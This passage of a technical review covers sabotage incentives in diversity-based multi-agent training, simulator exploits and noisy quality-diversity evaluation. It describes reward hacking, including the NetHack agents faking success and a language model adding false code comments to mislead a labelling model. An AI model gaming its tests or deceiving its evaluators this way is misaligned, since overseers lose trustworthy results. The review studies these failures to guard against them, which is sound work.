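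The baseline also failed with the three fixed partners it had not trained with, playing an average of 1.57 cards known to be unplayable. Of the twelve pairings between a baseline policy and an unfamiliar fixed partner, ten scored below 2 points and two scored about 10. These results are slightly more mixed than Cui and colleagues' description of near-zero scores with virtually every partner.

### Redrawing the partner at every move

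Cui and colleagues' remedy, ADVERSITY, makes it impossible to tell from the history of a game whether the next reward will be positive or negative. The new policy plays a practice game with itself, and at each turn the program does the following:

1. The policy chooses an action from what the player has seen so far.
2. The program draws an imaginary partner, which is the fixed partner with probability λ and a copy of the new policy otherwise.
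3. It draws hidden cards that fit what the player has seen. If it has drawn the fixed partner, it uses a model of which cards are likely if that partner had made all the earlier moves.
4. It plays the chosen action and the imaginary partner's reply, and records both rewards, with the sign reversed for the fixed partner.
5. It discards the imaginary cards and carries on with the practice game.

The value that the policy learns for its action is

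w(r₁ + γr₂) + γ²V,

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards, V is the estimated value of the rest of the game, and w is −1 for the fixed partner and 1 for a copy.

At λ = 0.25, a move that loses one point with any partner changes the expected reward by −0.75 + 0.25 = −0.5. A hint that a copy of the policy reads correctly but the fixed partner misreads increases the reward with either partner. Training therefore favours such hints over playing unplayable cards.

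ADVERSITY also has to prevent private codes between copies, so it trains seven policies in a hierarchy. The first interprets earlier moves as if a random player had made them, so a hint conveys only its literal content. Each later policy interprets moves as if the policy one level below had made them. The repulsion λ starts at 0.25, falls by 0.08 a level and is zero for the last three levels. The new style persists without repulsion because each level bases its interpretation of moves on the level below.

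| Fixed partner | Cards known to be unplayable, per game: baseline | ADVERSITY | Score with the fixed partner: ADVERSITY | Score between separate runs: baseline | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours rank hints | 2.36 | 0.06 | 1.94 | 0.64 | 24.09 |
| Favours colour hints | 1.14 | 0.10 | 2.98 | 1.36 | 10.93 |
| Imitates humans | 2.17 | 0.05 | 7.48 | 6.22 | 21.38 |
| Off-belief learning | 2.04 | 0.09 | 9.07 | 3.39 | 8.33 |

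ADVERSITY's policies scored about 24 in self-play. They played unplayable cards about as often as off-belief policies do with copies of themselves (0.057 a game), so these plays look like ordinary error. They were responsible for an average of 1.42 of the three lives lost in a game, about half, compared with 2.67 for the baseline.

One of the new policies clearly learned a convention that other players share. It was trained against the partner that favours rank hints, and it used colour hints to mark playable cards. It scored about 2 points with that partner but about 20 with the one that favours colour hints.

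The results are weaker for the off-belief partner. The policy from one run scored about 4 points or less with each of the other seven policies in the comparison, even though it rarely played a card known to be unplayable. Policies from separate runs against this partner also scored poorly together, averaging 8.33. Evidently, a policy can avoid sabotage and still be too brittle to be a useful partner.

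Cui and colleagues say ADVERSITY's main limitation is the amount of computation it needs, which makes a large population hard to train. It also needs a simulator, a model of the hidden information for every level, and a game in which players take turns and see each other's actions. Sarkar and colleagues point out that it doesn't work when both players see everything, because there is no hidden state to reinterpret.

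### Practising from a stranger's positions

Sarkar and colleagues developed mixed-play for games like that. The program picks a random step in each episode. Until then, it chooses moves at random from self-play and cross-play and doesn't train on them. From that step on, the policy plays with a copy of itself for the normal reward. The full method, CoMeDi, trains policies one after another, and each minimises

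−J(π, π) + αJ(π, π*) − βJ_mixed(π, π*),

where π* is the earlier policy most compatible with π. A robot that blocks the doorway after a failed handshake now loses reward whenever an episode of mixed-play puts it in that position with a copy.

One experiment tested different values of β in a game where two players stand on a line with five positions. Both must move at every step, and they earn a high reward for landing on the same position. If either steps off the line, the game ends with a large penalty.

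| β | Self-play score | Cross-play score with the first policy | Cross-play games in which a player steps off | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% | 24% |

Without mixed-play, the second policy sabotages some games and plays imperfectly with itself. At β = 1, mixed-play overcorrects, and the second policy repeats the first one's moves in 24 per cent of games. The best setting was β = 0.5, but this value may not carry over to another game.

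Mixed-play also helped when 25 people played Overcooked with agents trained on different populations. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agent trained on CoMeDi's policies averaged 3.68 points, compared with 3.25 for an expert human partner, 2.48 for the same method without mixed-play, and 2.08 for ordinary self-play training.

In 2025, Loo and colleagues tested whether mixed-play, the training method used in CoMeDi, removes sabotage completely. Simulated particles had to meet at one of four landmarks, and an episode ended early if a particle crossed a boundary. They trained eight policies each with CoMeDi and LIPO, and counted early endings in cross-play as sabotage. These occurred in 59 per cent of episodes for LIPO and 9 per cent for CoMeDi. Some of LIPO's early endings may have been due to incompetence, since its policies averaged 2.12 in self-play, compared with 30.67 for CoMeDi's. Almost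 all of CoMeDi's early endings came from its last two policies, which had rates of 17.5 and 57 per cent, so mixed-play may become less effective as the population grows.

Loo and colleagues' method reduced the rate to 1.1 per cent. CoMeDi switches to self-play at one random point in an episode, while their method uses a model of the game to simulate self-play from every state that cross-play reaches. Their method also needs only b episodes per training step, regardless of population size, where b is the number needed with one partner. With m policies in the population, LIPO needs bm episodes and CoMeDi needs b(m + 1). However, Loo and colleagues' method must first learn an accurate model of the game if none is supplied.

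### Sabotage without recognising anyone

Both ADVERSITY and mixed-play make it harder for a policy to tell a stranger from a copy of itself. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is not enough, because a policy can lower its cross-play score without recognising its partner. The paper illustrates this with a one-move game in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and both receive the number in the cell.

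| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a search for two different teams maximises their total self-play score minus λ times their total cross-play score. The natural choices are A with C and B with E. Each team earns 1 in self-play, and the mixed teams, A with E and B with C, earn 0, so the objective is 2.

If the first team replaces C with D, the self-play total falls to 1.9, but pairing B with D yields −1 in cross-play. The objective becomes 1.9 + λ, which is 2.15 at λ = 0.25, the value Lauffer and colleagues use in their experiments. D scores higher than C on this objective whenever λ is above 0.1, even though D gives a lower payoff than C whichever row the other player picks. Lauffer and colleagues count choosing D as sabotage too, although the player makes the same bad move with its own partner.

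The game has only one move, so there is no handshake to disrupt. Redrawing the partner as ADVERSITY does, with λ = 0.25, still favours D. Moving from C to D loses 0.1 with a copy and gains 1 from the reversed reward with the stranger, so the expected change is −0.075 + 0.25 = 0.175. Mixed-play has no earlier moves to mix, so it only adds more self-play, which makes D less attractive. A large enough weight on cross-play makes D the better choice again.

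The argument is stronger against mixed-play than against ADVERSITY, because λ is zero in ADVERSITY's last three levels, which removes the advantage of D. Lauffer and colleagues also tested mixed-play but not ADVERSITY.

Their remedy is to allow only policies that are a best response to some possible partner:

maximise the diversity objective, subject to: for every πᵢ there is a partner π′ with which no other policy would earn more than πᵢ.

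C is a best response to A, and E is a best response to B. D is not a best response to A, B or any random mixture of the two. The search therefore cannot use D and has to pair A with C and B with E.

Checking every possible partner is impractical, so their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient (RPG), gives each policy a training partner called a manipulator. The policy learns only to earn as much as possible with its manipulator. The manipulator has a different aim, which is to play in such a way that the policy's next learning step improves the diversity objective. It finds out how by calculating the effect of its own behaviour on that step:

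policy: θ′ = θ + ∇J(θ, θ_M)

manipulator: θ_M ← θ_M + ∇O(θ′),

where θ and θ_M are the parameters of the two networks, O is the diversity objective, and the second gradient is with respect to θ_M. After training, the researchers discard the manipulators.

### What Rational Policy Gradient found

Lauffer and colleagues compared three methods in Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen. Plain training for high self-play and low cross-play scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play, and CoMeDi scored 220 and 2. Videos of cross-play showed the cooks standing in front of the plate dispenser so that nobody could serve a dish, so the low cross-play scores are not good evidence that the policies had found very different strategies. RPG's policies scored 240 in both conditions.

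The researchers conclude that this kitchen allows very little real diversity. If so, the low cross-play scores of other methods should be re-examined. For example, Loo and colleagues report 10.23 dishes in self-play and 0.43 in cross-play for their method in Cramped Room, and treat the gap as evidence of diversity. They didn't measure sabotage there, because it is hard to define in a complex game.

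Another of Lauffer and colleagues' results complicates their conclusion. They used RPG to attack a fixed policy in the same kitchen, and it found a partner that reduced the score from 240 to 4.6. They explain on their project page that the fixed policy always moved clockwise around its partner and couldn't adapt to one that moved anticlockwise. Both directions are sensible, so the kitchen has at least two conventions that can clash. RPG's population may have scored 240 in cross-play because its members had learned to adapt to each other. The algorithm encourages this by giving every policy a little ordinary practice with the others.

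RPG finds different strategies when a game clearly has them. In a game where two players earn a reward by collecting coins of the same colour, its policies specialised in different colours. In cross-play, each policy began with its own colour and then switched to a matching coin for part of the reward. In a version with an added corner where both players lost points, CoMeDi's policy learned to go to that corner in cross-play, while RPG's policies avoided it.

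The Hanabi experiments used reduced versions of the game with three or four colours and ranks. Policies from separate RPG runs played together about as well as, or better than, those from ordinary self-play training. Ordinary training with a larger bonus for random actions also did well. The policies had no memory, and the researchers suggest that this or the smaller game may have kept ordinary training from developing specialised strategies. These results therefore can't be compared directly with Cui and colleagues' results on the full game.

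RPG takes about three times as long as training that simply maximizes self-play scores and minimizes cross-play scores. Its gradient estimates are noisy, so it needs large batches of data, and it comes with no proof that it reaches policies that satisfy the constraint. The amount of practice with other policies also needs tuning. More practice makes the policies more adaptable but less diverse, and too much leaves the manipulators with no influence.

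### Creating partners by blocking states

A method from 2026 avoids the incentive for sabotage by not rewarding low cross-play scores at all. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) create different partners by penalising them for going near chosen states:

r̃ = r − α Σ 1/(‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε).

Here s′ is the state the team reaches, the sum runs over the blocked states s̃, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the program blocks the left doorway, the partner learns to use the right one. The agent that will eventually work with unfamiliar teammates trains half the time with copies of itself and half with partners trained this way, without information about which states are blocked.

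Blocking an essential state, such as the place where cooks collect plates, would produce partners that can't do the task. The program therefore estimates the drop in return, ΔV, from blocking each state, and blocks states with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). At β = 0 every state is equally likely to be blocked. As β rises to 1 during training, a block that lowers the return by 3 points becomes about a twentieth as likely as one that doesn't lower it.

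In one test, four agents each had to reach a different one of four goals, which they could divide among themselves in 24 ways. The table gives the average return for this test and the cross-play results from two Overcooked kitchens. A high cross-play score is desirable here because it measures how well the agent cooperates with unfamiliar partners, not how diverse its training partners are.

| Task | Ordinary self-play training | Best earlier method | State blocking |
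|---|---|---|---|
| Four goals, cross-play | 77 | 236 | 957 |
| Counter Circuit, cross-play | 32 | 107 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring, cross-play | 41 | 175 | 316 |

In Counter Circuit, choosing the blocked states uniformly reduced the cross-play score from 168 to 119. In a separate test with 40 people, the agents trained with state blocking scored highest in all five kitchens.

These results don't show how state blocking compares with ADVERSITY, CoMeDi or RPG. Kang and colleagues didn't compare it with any method that minimises cross-play, and they didn't measure sabotage. They also tuned the penalty and the number of blocked states for each environment. State blocking can still produce trivial differences. For example, blocking the states in which a lamp is lit just produces a partner that leaves the lamp off.

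Removing sabotage may also matter less for training than the Hanabi experiment suggests. *JaxAHT* (2026) compared methods for training with unfamiliar partners under equal computing budgets, after testing up to 140 settings for each method on each task. No method was best on every task. The three strongest included CoMeDi and a method with no diversity objective, which collects policies from different random seeds and from earlier points in their training. The comparison did not include ADVERSITY, RPG or state blocking.

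### What counts as reasonable play

Every remedy assumes some idea of how a reasonable partner behaves. Cui and colleagues give three informal signs of a reasonable policy: it doesn't sabotage unfamiliar partners, it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices such as which colour means what, and its score falls gradually as partners become less familiar. They can measure these in Hanabi but offer no test that applies to every game.

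Lauffer and colleagues' rule is exact, but it still allows some sabotage because a best response only has to be optimal in the situations it reaches with the partner in question. One example is the robot that flashes its lamp and blocks anyone who doesn't flash back. If flashing carries no penalty, the robot earns the full return with a partner that always flashes, so it is a best response and the rule allows it. RPG's practice with other policies still discourages such behaviour.

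Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) instead ask in *ROTATE* whether some partner could still do well from each situation a policy reaches, including those it reaches only with unfamiliar partners. Their method searches for partners with which the current agent does much worse than the best possible partner would. It adds a reward for how well that best partner could do from the states visited.

The test was a five-round game in which two players earn a point when their choices match, but either can choose an action that loses a point and ends the game. The game can be in 341 situations before it ends. In more than a third of them, partners trained only to maximise the agent's shortfall from the start of the game almost always chose the game-ending action. Partners trained with ROTATE had a close to zero probability of choosing it in every situation.

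A policy can satisfy either rule without satisfying the other. The robot with the lamp is a best response to one partner but leaves others unable to get through the door. A policy can also be competent everywhere without being the best response to anyone. ROTATE's theoretical guarantee covers only average competence over the visited states, so it allows failures in a few of them.

Wang and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a policy is a saboteur. They describe a robot chef in a narrow kitchen that stops for the rest of the episode if someone comes too close. A designer may have trained it to put safety first, or a diversity objective may have rewarded it for failing with unfamiliar partners. Its behaviour would be the same in both cases, so they define sabotage as a property of the training objective. This definition is useful for choosing an objective, but it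 doesn't help someone who has only the finished policy decide whether to use it.

Testing whether a policy is competent also requires knowing how well the best possible partner would do with it. This is usually estimated by training a new agent with that policy alone, while the policy stays fixed. *JaxAHT* reports that the estimate can be too low, because agents trained with many partners sometimes did better with the policy than the agent trained only with it. A policy can therefore look incompetent just because it is hard to learn to play with. Wang and colleagues checked their own estimates and found some error but no consistent bias.

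People don't always play the best response either. In another of Lauffer and colleagues' matrix games, two incompatible conventions each give a reward of 0.9, while a third option gives 1 whatever the partner does. Under their rule, only the third option is rational, so RPG gives up both conventions. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately train with suboptimal partners because human partners often play suboptimally.

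## Exploiting simulator faults and lucky evaluations

A policy can score well without being competent, either because it exploits a simulator fault, such as a crack in the wall of the robot's room, or because it got lucky in the few episodes used to evaluate it. A return floor removes neither kind of policy, since both have a high measured return.

### Why a search for difference reaches faults

Designers mostly test a simulator on the behaviour they expect, so the faults they miss tend to lie in unusual situations. A search that rewards difference pushes policies towards those situations. For example, a robot can earn the full return by going through the crack, which still counts as a new behaviour after other policies have used both doors.

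Faults are common even in new simulators. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026), AI agents built 25 simulations of physical tasks such as pouring liquid and folding cloth. Another agent then tried to break each one using only actions the robot was allowed to take, and found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a welding simulation, auditors found that the physics engine moved a loose bracket but the heat model kept a copy in the old position, so the robot could weld a bracket that was no longer there.

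Suppose each policy has a 5 per cent chance of relying on a fault. This figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured the true rate. If 20 policies are independent, the chance that at least one relies on a fault is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

Policies trained by the same algorithm in the same simulator are rarely independent. If they tend to find the same exploits, a few sets of policies will contain many exploits and most will contain none. If all 20 policies in a set are identical, the chance that the set contains an exploit falls to 0.05, the same as for a single policy.

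Repulsion between policies has the opposite effect. If it stops any two policies in a set from both using a fault but leaves the average rate at 5 per cent, a set of 20 still contains one exploit on average. Since no set can contain more than one, every set must contain exactly one, and the probability that a set contains an exploit is 1.

Repulsion may also change each policy's risk of exploiting a fault. If five policies take the real strategies at the usual 5 per cent risk, and the risk for the other 15 rises to 15 per cent because they have to go somewhere else, the probability of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.85¹⁵, or 0.93. But if switching a lamp on is enough to satisfy the diversity measure, the policies can differ without using the fault, and the risk may hardly change. Repulsion can even reduce the number of exploits. When a fault yields more reward than any real strategy,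 plain reward maximisation may lead all 20 policies to it, and repulsion would push 19 of them away.

### Documented cases

Most of the evidence comes from anecdotes. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collected 32 from evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a population of candidates and keeps the ones that score best. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) added 26 from reinforcement learning and other fields. The table lists eight cases from the two collections.

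| Behaviour | What the search rewarded | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmers twitch small body parts to go faster | Task score | Physics fault |
| Jumpers knock their own corners together and shoot into the air | Task score | Physics fault |
| Soft robots sink into the ground and vibrate along it | Task score | Physics fault |
| A player of the video game Q*bert makes the platforms blink and collects points | Task score | Software bug |
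| Hide-and-seek players surf over walls on boxes | Winning | Physics fault |
| A six-legged robot walks on its elbows | Speed, for every pattern of foot contact | Legitimate surprise |
| A robot arm forces its disabled gripper open | Many different positions for a box | Probably a legitimate surprise |
| A humanoid glides along on its hips | Many patterns of foot contact | Removal of a rule against falling |

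The physics faults all let policies move in ways that should have been impossible. Karl Sims's 1994 swimmers exploited a crude method of calculating motion, whose errors grew at high speed and added energy. The soft robots exploited a shortcut that simulated small bodies in coarser time steps. A robot with only a few cells could sink into the ground between two steps, and the simulator then pushed it out with a force that propelled it. In the 2020 hide-and-seek experiment, players could apply a force to themselves even when off the ground, so a player standing on a box could ride it.

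The six-legged robot comes from *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), in which Cully and colleagues prepared a robot to keep walking after damage. To find policies that were both varied and good, they used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity search that divides behaviour into cells and keeps the best-scoring policy found for each. They defined the cells by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. According to Lehman and colleagues, the team expected the cell where no foot ever touched the ground to stay empty, but the search filled it with a policy that flipped the robot onto its back and made it walk on its elbows.

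MAP-Elites also controlled a robot arm whose gripper the researchers had stopped from opening, so that the arm could only push a box. The arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and then carried the box. Lehman and colleagues list this among the cases that exposed bugs, but they describe no error in the simulator's physics. The researchers seem to have wrongly assumed that the gripper would stay shut.

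In a similar, more recent case, Batra and colleagues wanted as many humanoid gaits as possible, so they removed the rule that ends an episode when the robot's body drops too low. The robot fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, its feet almost never touching the ground. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit and compare it to elbow walking, which the 2018 collection had classed as unexpected but valid. The physics may be sound in both cases. Whether the gait is acceptable depends on whether the researchers wanted any way of moving or only upright walking.

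In the table, every clear physics fault came from plain reward maximisation, while the searches for diversity mostly produced legitimate surprises. This is only weak evidence against the idea that diversity pressure leads to more exploits, because researchers chose the anecdotes for their interest and neither collection reports how often exploits occur. There appears to be no controlled experiment that compares the number of exploits the same search produces with and without diversity pressure.

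Better exploration can uncover a fault that earlier searches missed. In 2024, Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to find a character called the Oracle in the dungeon game NetHack, with extra rewards based on a language model's assessments of progress. Their agents succeeded 40 per cent of the time without going down to the Oracle's level. They ate a monster that causes hallucinations and waited until another monster looked like the Oracle, which satisfied the success test. Previous algorithms had not found this exploit, and the researchers suspect that theirs did because it explored more deeply. However, their method did not reward differences between policies.

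Diversity pressure did produce a clear exploit when the diversity measure was faulty. In another 2024 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required. The aim was to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. In a version that started with only three puzzles, the first model began adding false comments about which skills the code used. The second model copied those skills into its labels, and most of the archive filled with irrelevant code. The researchers fixed this by showing the labelling model only the code, without the comments.

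### Archives full of lucky policies

Even a simulator without faults can give a misleading score if chance affects the result. Suppose the floor of the robot's room is slippery, and a poor policy reaches a door in one run out of ten. MAP-Elites normally tests each new policy once. If 20 such policies compete for the same cell, the chance that at least one reaches a door is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 0.88. A lucky policy enters the archive with a return of 1. A later policy that reaches the door every time also scores 1, but a new policy must beat the existing score to enter the cell, so the archive keeps the poor policy.

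According to *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (Flageat and Cully, 2023), MAP-Elites often keeps lucky policies because it creates new policies by slightly changing the ones it has kept. It therefore tests similar policies repeatedly until one happens to score well.

Chance can also put a policy in the wrong cell. An erratic policy may behave differently from one run to the next, so a few near-copies of it can fill several cells. MAP-Elites tends to favour erratic policies for this reason, which makes the archive look more diverse than it is.

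Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, tested MAP-Elites on a mathematical test function, a simulated arm with eight joints and a simulated six-legged robot. They added random noise to both the score and the measured behaviour. After the search, they tested each archived policy 50 times and found that fewer than 20 per cent belonged in their assigned cells. The grids had about 10,000 cells, so a small error could move a policy into a neighbouring cell. With a coarser grid, fewer policies would probably have been misplaced.

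Later studies also measured the lost score. If S is the total score recorded in the archive, and S′ is the total after testing every policy many times and moving it to its proper cell, then

loss = (S − S′)/S.

An archive whose total falls from 1,000 to 600 when corrected has a loss of 0.4. In their 2023 comparison, Flageat and Cully tested each policy 512 times on four simulated tasks, and MAP-Elites consistently had the worst losses. On a two-legged walker, it ended with a lower corrected total than a search that filled its archive with random policies.

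Even small, ordinary variations between trials can produce lucky scores. In *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) used four walking robots whose joints started in slightly different positions each time. Every method they re-tested lost some of its score. Two methods that use gradients had low losses. One of them estimated its gradients from many trials and tested each new policy 30 times, so a single lucky run had less influence. Most of the reinforcement learning methods in the earlier sections also learn from many episodes, which should make them less vulnerable than MAP-Elites. Their reported scores can still be lucky if the final evaluation is short.

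### Testing policies more than once

Repeating each evaluation and averaging the results reduces the effect of luck, but it leaves fewer runs for new policies. Averaging N independent runs divides the standard deviation of the error by √N, so halving it takes four times as many runs. With 1,024 runs, a search can test 1,024 new policies once each or 128 policies eight times each.

In the 2022 study, testing each policy ten times reduced the loss on all four walking tasks. But in 2023, Flageat and Cully found that testing every new policy a fixed number of times could also hold back the search. On the six-legged robot and the four-legged Ant, repeated testing did no better overall than ordinary MAP-Elites and found a smaller variety of behaviour. They suggest that early walkers are nearly always unreliable, and that rejecting them removes policies the search could have improved.

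One proposed alternative admits a policy after a single test, then retests the whole archive each round and updates the averages. It also keeps spare policies in each cell in case the top policy turns out to belong in a different cell. It clearly beat older methods on Ant, the hardest task.

Deep-Grid, a method from 2020, avoids repeated tests by storing up to 50 policies in each cell. Once a cell is full, each new policy replaces a random one, regardless of score. If a policy behaves consistently, its slightly altered copies keep landing in the same cell and gradually replace the other policies there. Deep-Grid misplaced only about 20 per cent of cells in the 2020 tests, but on the 2022 walking tasks its losses were close to those of MAP-Elites. The policies in the walking tasks were neural networks with about 20,000 parameters. Two such networks that behave similarly may have little else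 in common, so the reliability of one is weak evidence for the reliability of the other.

Even with better estimates, users must still choose which policy to keep. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the example of a robot that can walk reliably at 90 per cent of its top speed, or faster with a greater risk of falling. Someone who needs a backup policy would probably choose the slower gait. *Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports expected scores alongside the usual archive scores, which can mislead when results vary.

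Repeated evaluation doesn't catch a policy that exploits a simulator fault, because the fault is present on every run. Finding the fault requires changing the simulator.

### Varied physics and a second simulator

Randomising the physics means running each policy in many versions of a simulator, with different friction, object weights or time steps. This exposes an exploit only if it changes what the exploit depends on. The soft robots' vibration depended on coarse time steps, so it should stop working in versions with finer ones. Box surfing would probably survive changes in friction and weight, because players could still push themselves while off the ground.

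How the search combines scores from different versions also matters. The Q*bert bug raised the best score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. If an exploit that large worked in just one version out of twenty, its average score would still beat a score of 24,000 earned without the bug. Requiring a minimum score in every version would exclude the exploit, but would also exclude a legitimate strategy that fails under a few unlikely conditions.

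A second simulator, with different code for motion and collisions, can reveal errors that no change of settings would. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) describes a two-simulator approach to whole-body movement for Nao, a small humanoid robot. Suppose one exploit in ten also works in the second simulator. If the searcher rejects every policy that fails there, the 5 per cent risk per policy falls to 0.5 per cent, and the chance that 20 independent policies include an exploit falls from 0.64 to about 0.10. This only holds if the second simulator is kept for testing, because a search that trains on both will favour exploits that work in both.

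Two simulators can also share a mistake. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) lists contacts, deformation and material variation among the things that remain hard to simulate. The success test may also be wrong. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot passes the test by inserting a part to the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. A second simulator with the same test would also accept the insertion, so the paper recommends checking success tests against physical results.

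The problem is harder when the simulator is a neural network trained on recorded experience. In Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 experiment, an agent learned to play the video game Doom inside such a network. It found movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, which is impossible in the real game. A second network trained on the same recordings might well make the same mistake, because both would lack data about those movements.

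### Predicting what will work on a real robot

The transferability approach uses a few tests on a real robot to guide a search in simulation. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013), in *The Transferability Approach*, start from the hypothesis that the most efficient solutions in simulation often exploit badly modelled physics. Their method, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2010) had tried on a four-legged robot, has two objectives:

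maximise performance in simulation

minimise the estimated difference between simulation and reality.

The program tests a few controllers on the robot and measures how much their behaviour differs from the simulation. It then estimates this difference for the untested controllers, and keeps a controller unless another has both a higher simulated speed and a smaller estimated difference. Suppose an ordinary gait has a simulated speed of 9 and an estimated difference of 1, while an exploit has a speed of 20 and a difference of 15. The program keeps both, and the designer can see from the estimated differences that the exploit probably won't work on the robot. In the 2010 experiment, the method needed only a few tests on the robot to find efficient gaits that transferred well.

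*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) built this check into a search for many different gaits. The estimates rely on similarities between controllers the robot has tried and ones it hasn't, so they become less dependable when the search deliberately produces gaits unlike the earlier ones. An unfamiliar kind of exploit may get a good estimate until someone tests it. A real test can also show that a strange gait, such as elbow walking, is usable.

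Search can also exploit flaws in tests run on real hardware. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce a steady signal. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers, so it would probably have failed in a room without them.

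## Checking whether the diversity found is real

Repeated tests and a second simulator can show that a policy's return is genuine, but not that the policy behaves differently from the others. Showing that requires evidence other than the score the search maximised.

### Why the training score is not enough

When a search maximises a diversity score, a high score mainly shows that the optimiser worked. Suppose that, among policies trained in the ordinary way, nine out of ten pairs with a high score use different doors. For those policies, the score is a good guide to whether a pair uses different doors. But a search that maximises the score doesn't pick pairs at random. If switching on the lamp is easier to learn than a second route, nearly all the pairs it returns will differ only in whether they switch on the lamp, and their scores will be just as high.

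An independent check needs a measure that training did not reward. The measure must respond to the difference the searcher wants, ignore irrelevant ones and leave out policies that fail. The check also needs a comparison with training that had no diversity pressure. Finding three strategies among four policies means little until the searcher knows how many would have appeared without that pressure.

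A check on diversity can be only partly independent of the search it evaluates. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) searches for varied situations in which a trained agent fails. It guides the search with one measure, then counts distinct failures by clustering the recorded episodes. But both steps use principal component analysis, which reduces many numbers to the few combinations that vary most, so a large but irrelevant variation could inflate both results.

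In *Quality-Similar Diversity via Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) let the user choose which behaviour should vary, such as how often a game character fires. They point out that with general-purpose measures, researchers don't know what kind of difference to expect until training ends, and often explain it in hindsight. However, their method is trained to maximise differences in the chosen behaviours, and their main score measures those same differences with the same distance formula. Scoring higher than methods that maximised something else is therefore weak evidence that its policies are more diverse. Their videos of the policies are a more independent check.

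Their score does handle failing policies well. It divides policies into ten bands by return and compares only those in the same band, so a policy that falls over adds nothing to the score by differing from one that walks. They also report a total for the bands above 60 per cent of the best return. On a simulated humanoid, the full score was 3.45 and the total for the higher bands was 1.39, so most of the measured diversity came from weaker policies.

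### High state entropy from one passing pattern

A diversity measure can mislead even if no policy was trained to optimise it. In their 2023 football experiments, Fu and colleagues first measured diversity by state entropy, which is higher when the states in a population's pooled trajectories are more spread out. They estimated it from the distances between each state and its nearest neighbours. The same estimate had suited StarCraft, where different winning strategies tend to use different parts of the map.

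In football's counter-attack scenario, state entropy did not match the diversity visible in the videos. Four ordinary training runs produced policies that kept passing to the same player, yet their state entropy was 0.0397, higher than the 0.0378 for four SIPO-RBF policies that used distinct passing strategies. Passes between nearby players hardly change the state, while shots from different positions change it a lot, so state entropy can miss differences in passing. The averages over all runs show the same mismatch.

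| Method, counter-attack scenario | State entropy | Distinct passing routes among four policies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, different seeds | 0.039 | 1.7 |
| SIPO-RBF | 0.037 | 3.3 |
| DIPG | 0.036 | 2.3 |
| RSPO | 0.034 | 2.0 |
| SIPO-WD | 0.031 | 3.0 |

Ordinary training has the highest entropy and the fewest routes.

Pooled entropy has another weakness, which may have contributed here. If Z is the policy that produced a state S, then

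H(S) = H(S|Z) + I(S;Z).

The first term on the right is the average entropy within each policy, and only the second measures differences between policies. Suppose four identical policies each shoot at random from eight positions. The pooled entropy of their shooting positions is ln 8, or 2.08, but I(S;Z) is 0. If each policy instead always shoots from a different position, the pooled entropy is only ln 4, or 1.39, but all of it comes from differences between policies.

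### Counting passing routes

Fu and colleagues replaced state entropy with a count of passing routes. For each policy, they took a winning episode and did the following:

1. They extracted the positions of the ball and the players at every time step.
2. They found the attacking player nearest to the ball.
3. They removed the steps at which that player was more than 0.03 away, in the game's units, because the ball was then usually travelling between players.
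4. They merged consecutive repeats of the same player.
5. They counted two policies as the same strategy if the remaining sequences had the same length and the same players in the same order.

For example, if the nearest players are 7, 7, 7, 9, 9 and 10 after the third step, the route is 7–9–10. An idle player's movements at the back of the pitch don't affect it. The researchers also tried the game engine's own record of who had the ball, but found it highly inaccurate when they compared it with the videos.

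The count ignores dribbling and shooting positions, and it treats 7–9 and 7–9–7–9 as different strategies, although a coach might call the second a longer version of the first. The researchers also adopted it after seeing that entropy disagreed with the videos. That was a good reason to change measures, but they chose the final one knowing which runs looked varied. SIPO's diversity reward also used the positions of the ball and the attackers, so the count is not entirely independent of that reward.

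Any count needs a rule for when two policies are the same. *Habitats* (2026), a framework that evolves objectives for agents, compares how policies score on one another's objectives. It rounds the normalised scores to one decimal place and merges policies whose scores then match. Scores of 0.14 and 0.16 therefore count as different, while 0.16 and 0.24 count as the same. Before counting, *Habitats* removes any policy whose score F on its own objective fails the test

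(F − μ)/(σ + ε) > 0.5,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a random policy's scores and ε is a small constant. This excludes policies that do nothing useful, but it is a much lower bar than 90 per cent of the best return.

### What ordinary training finds anyway

Reinforcement learning starts from random network weights and trains on partly random experience, so two runs of the same algorithm can settle on different strategies. A random-seed baseline measures how much variety this randomness produces on its own. The table compares ordinary training with two diversity methods in Fu and colleagues' football experiments.

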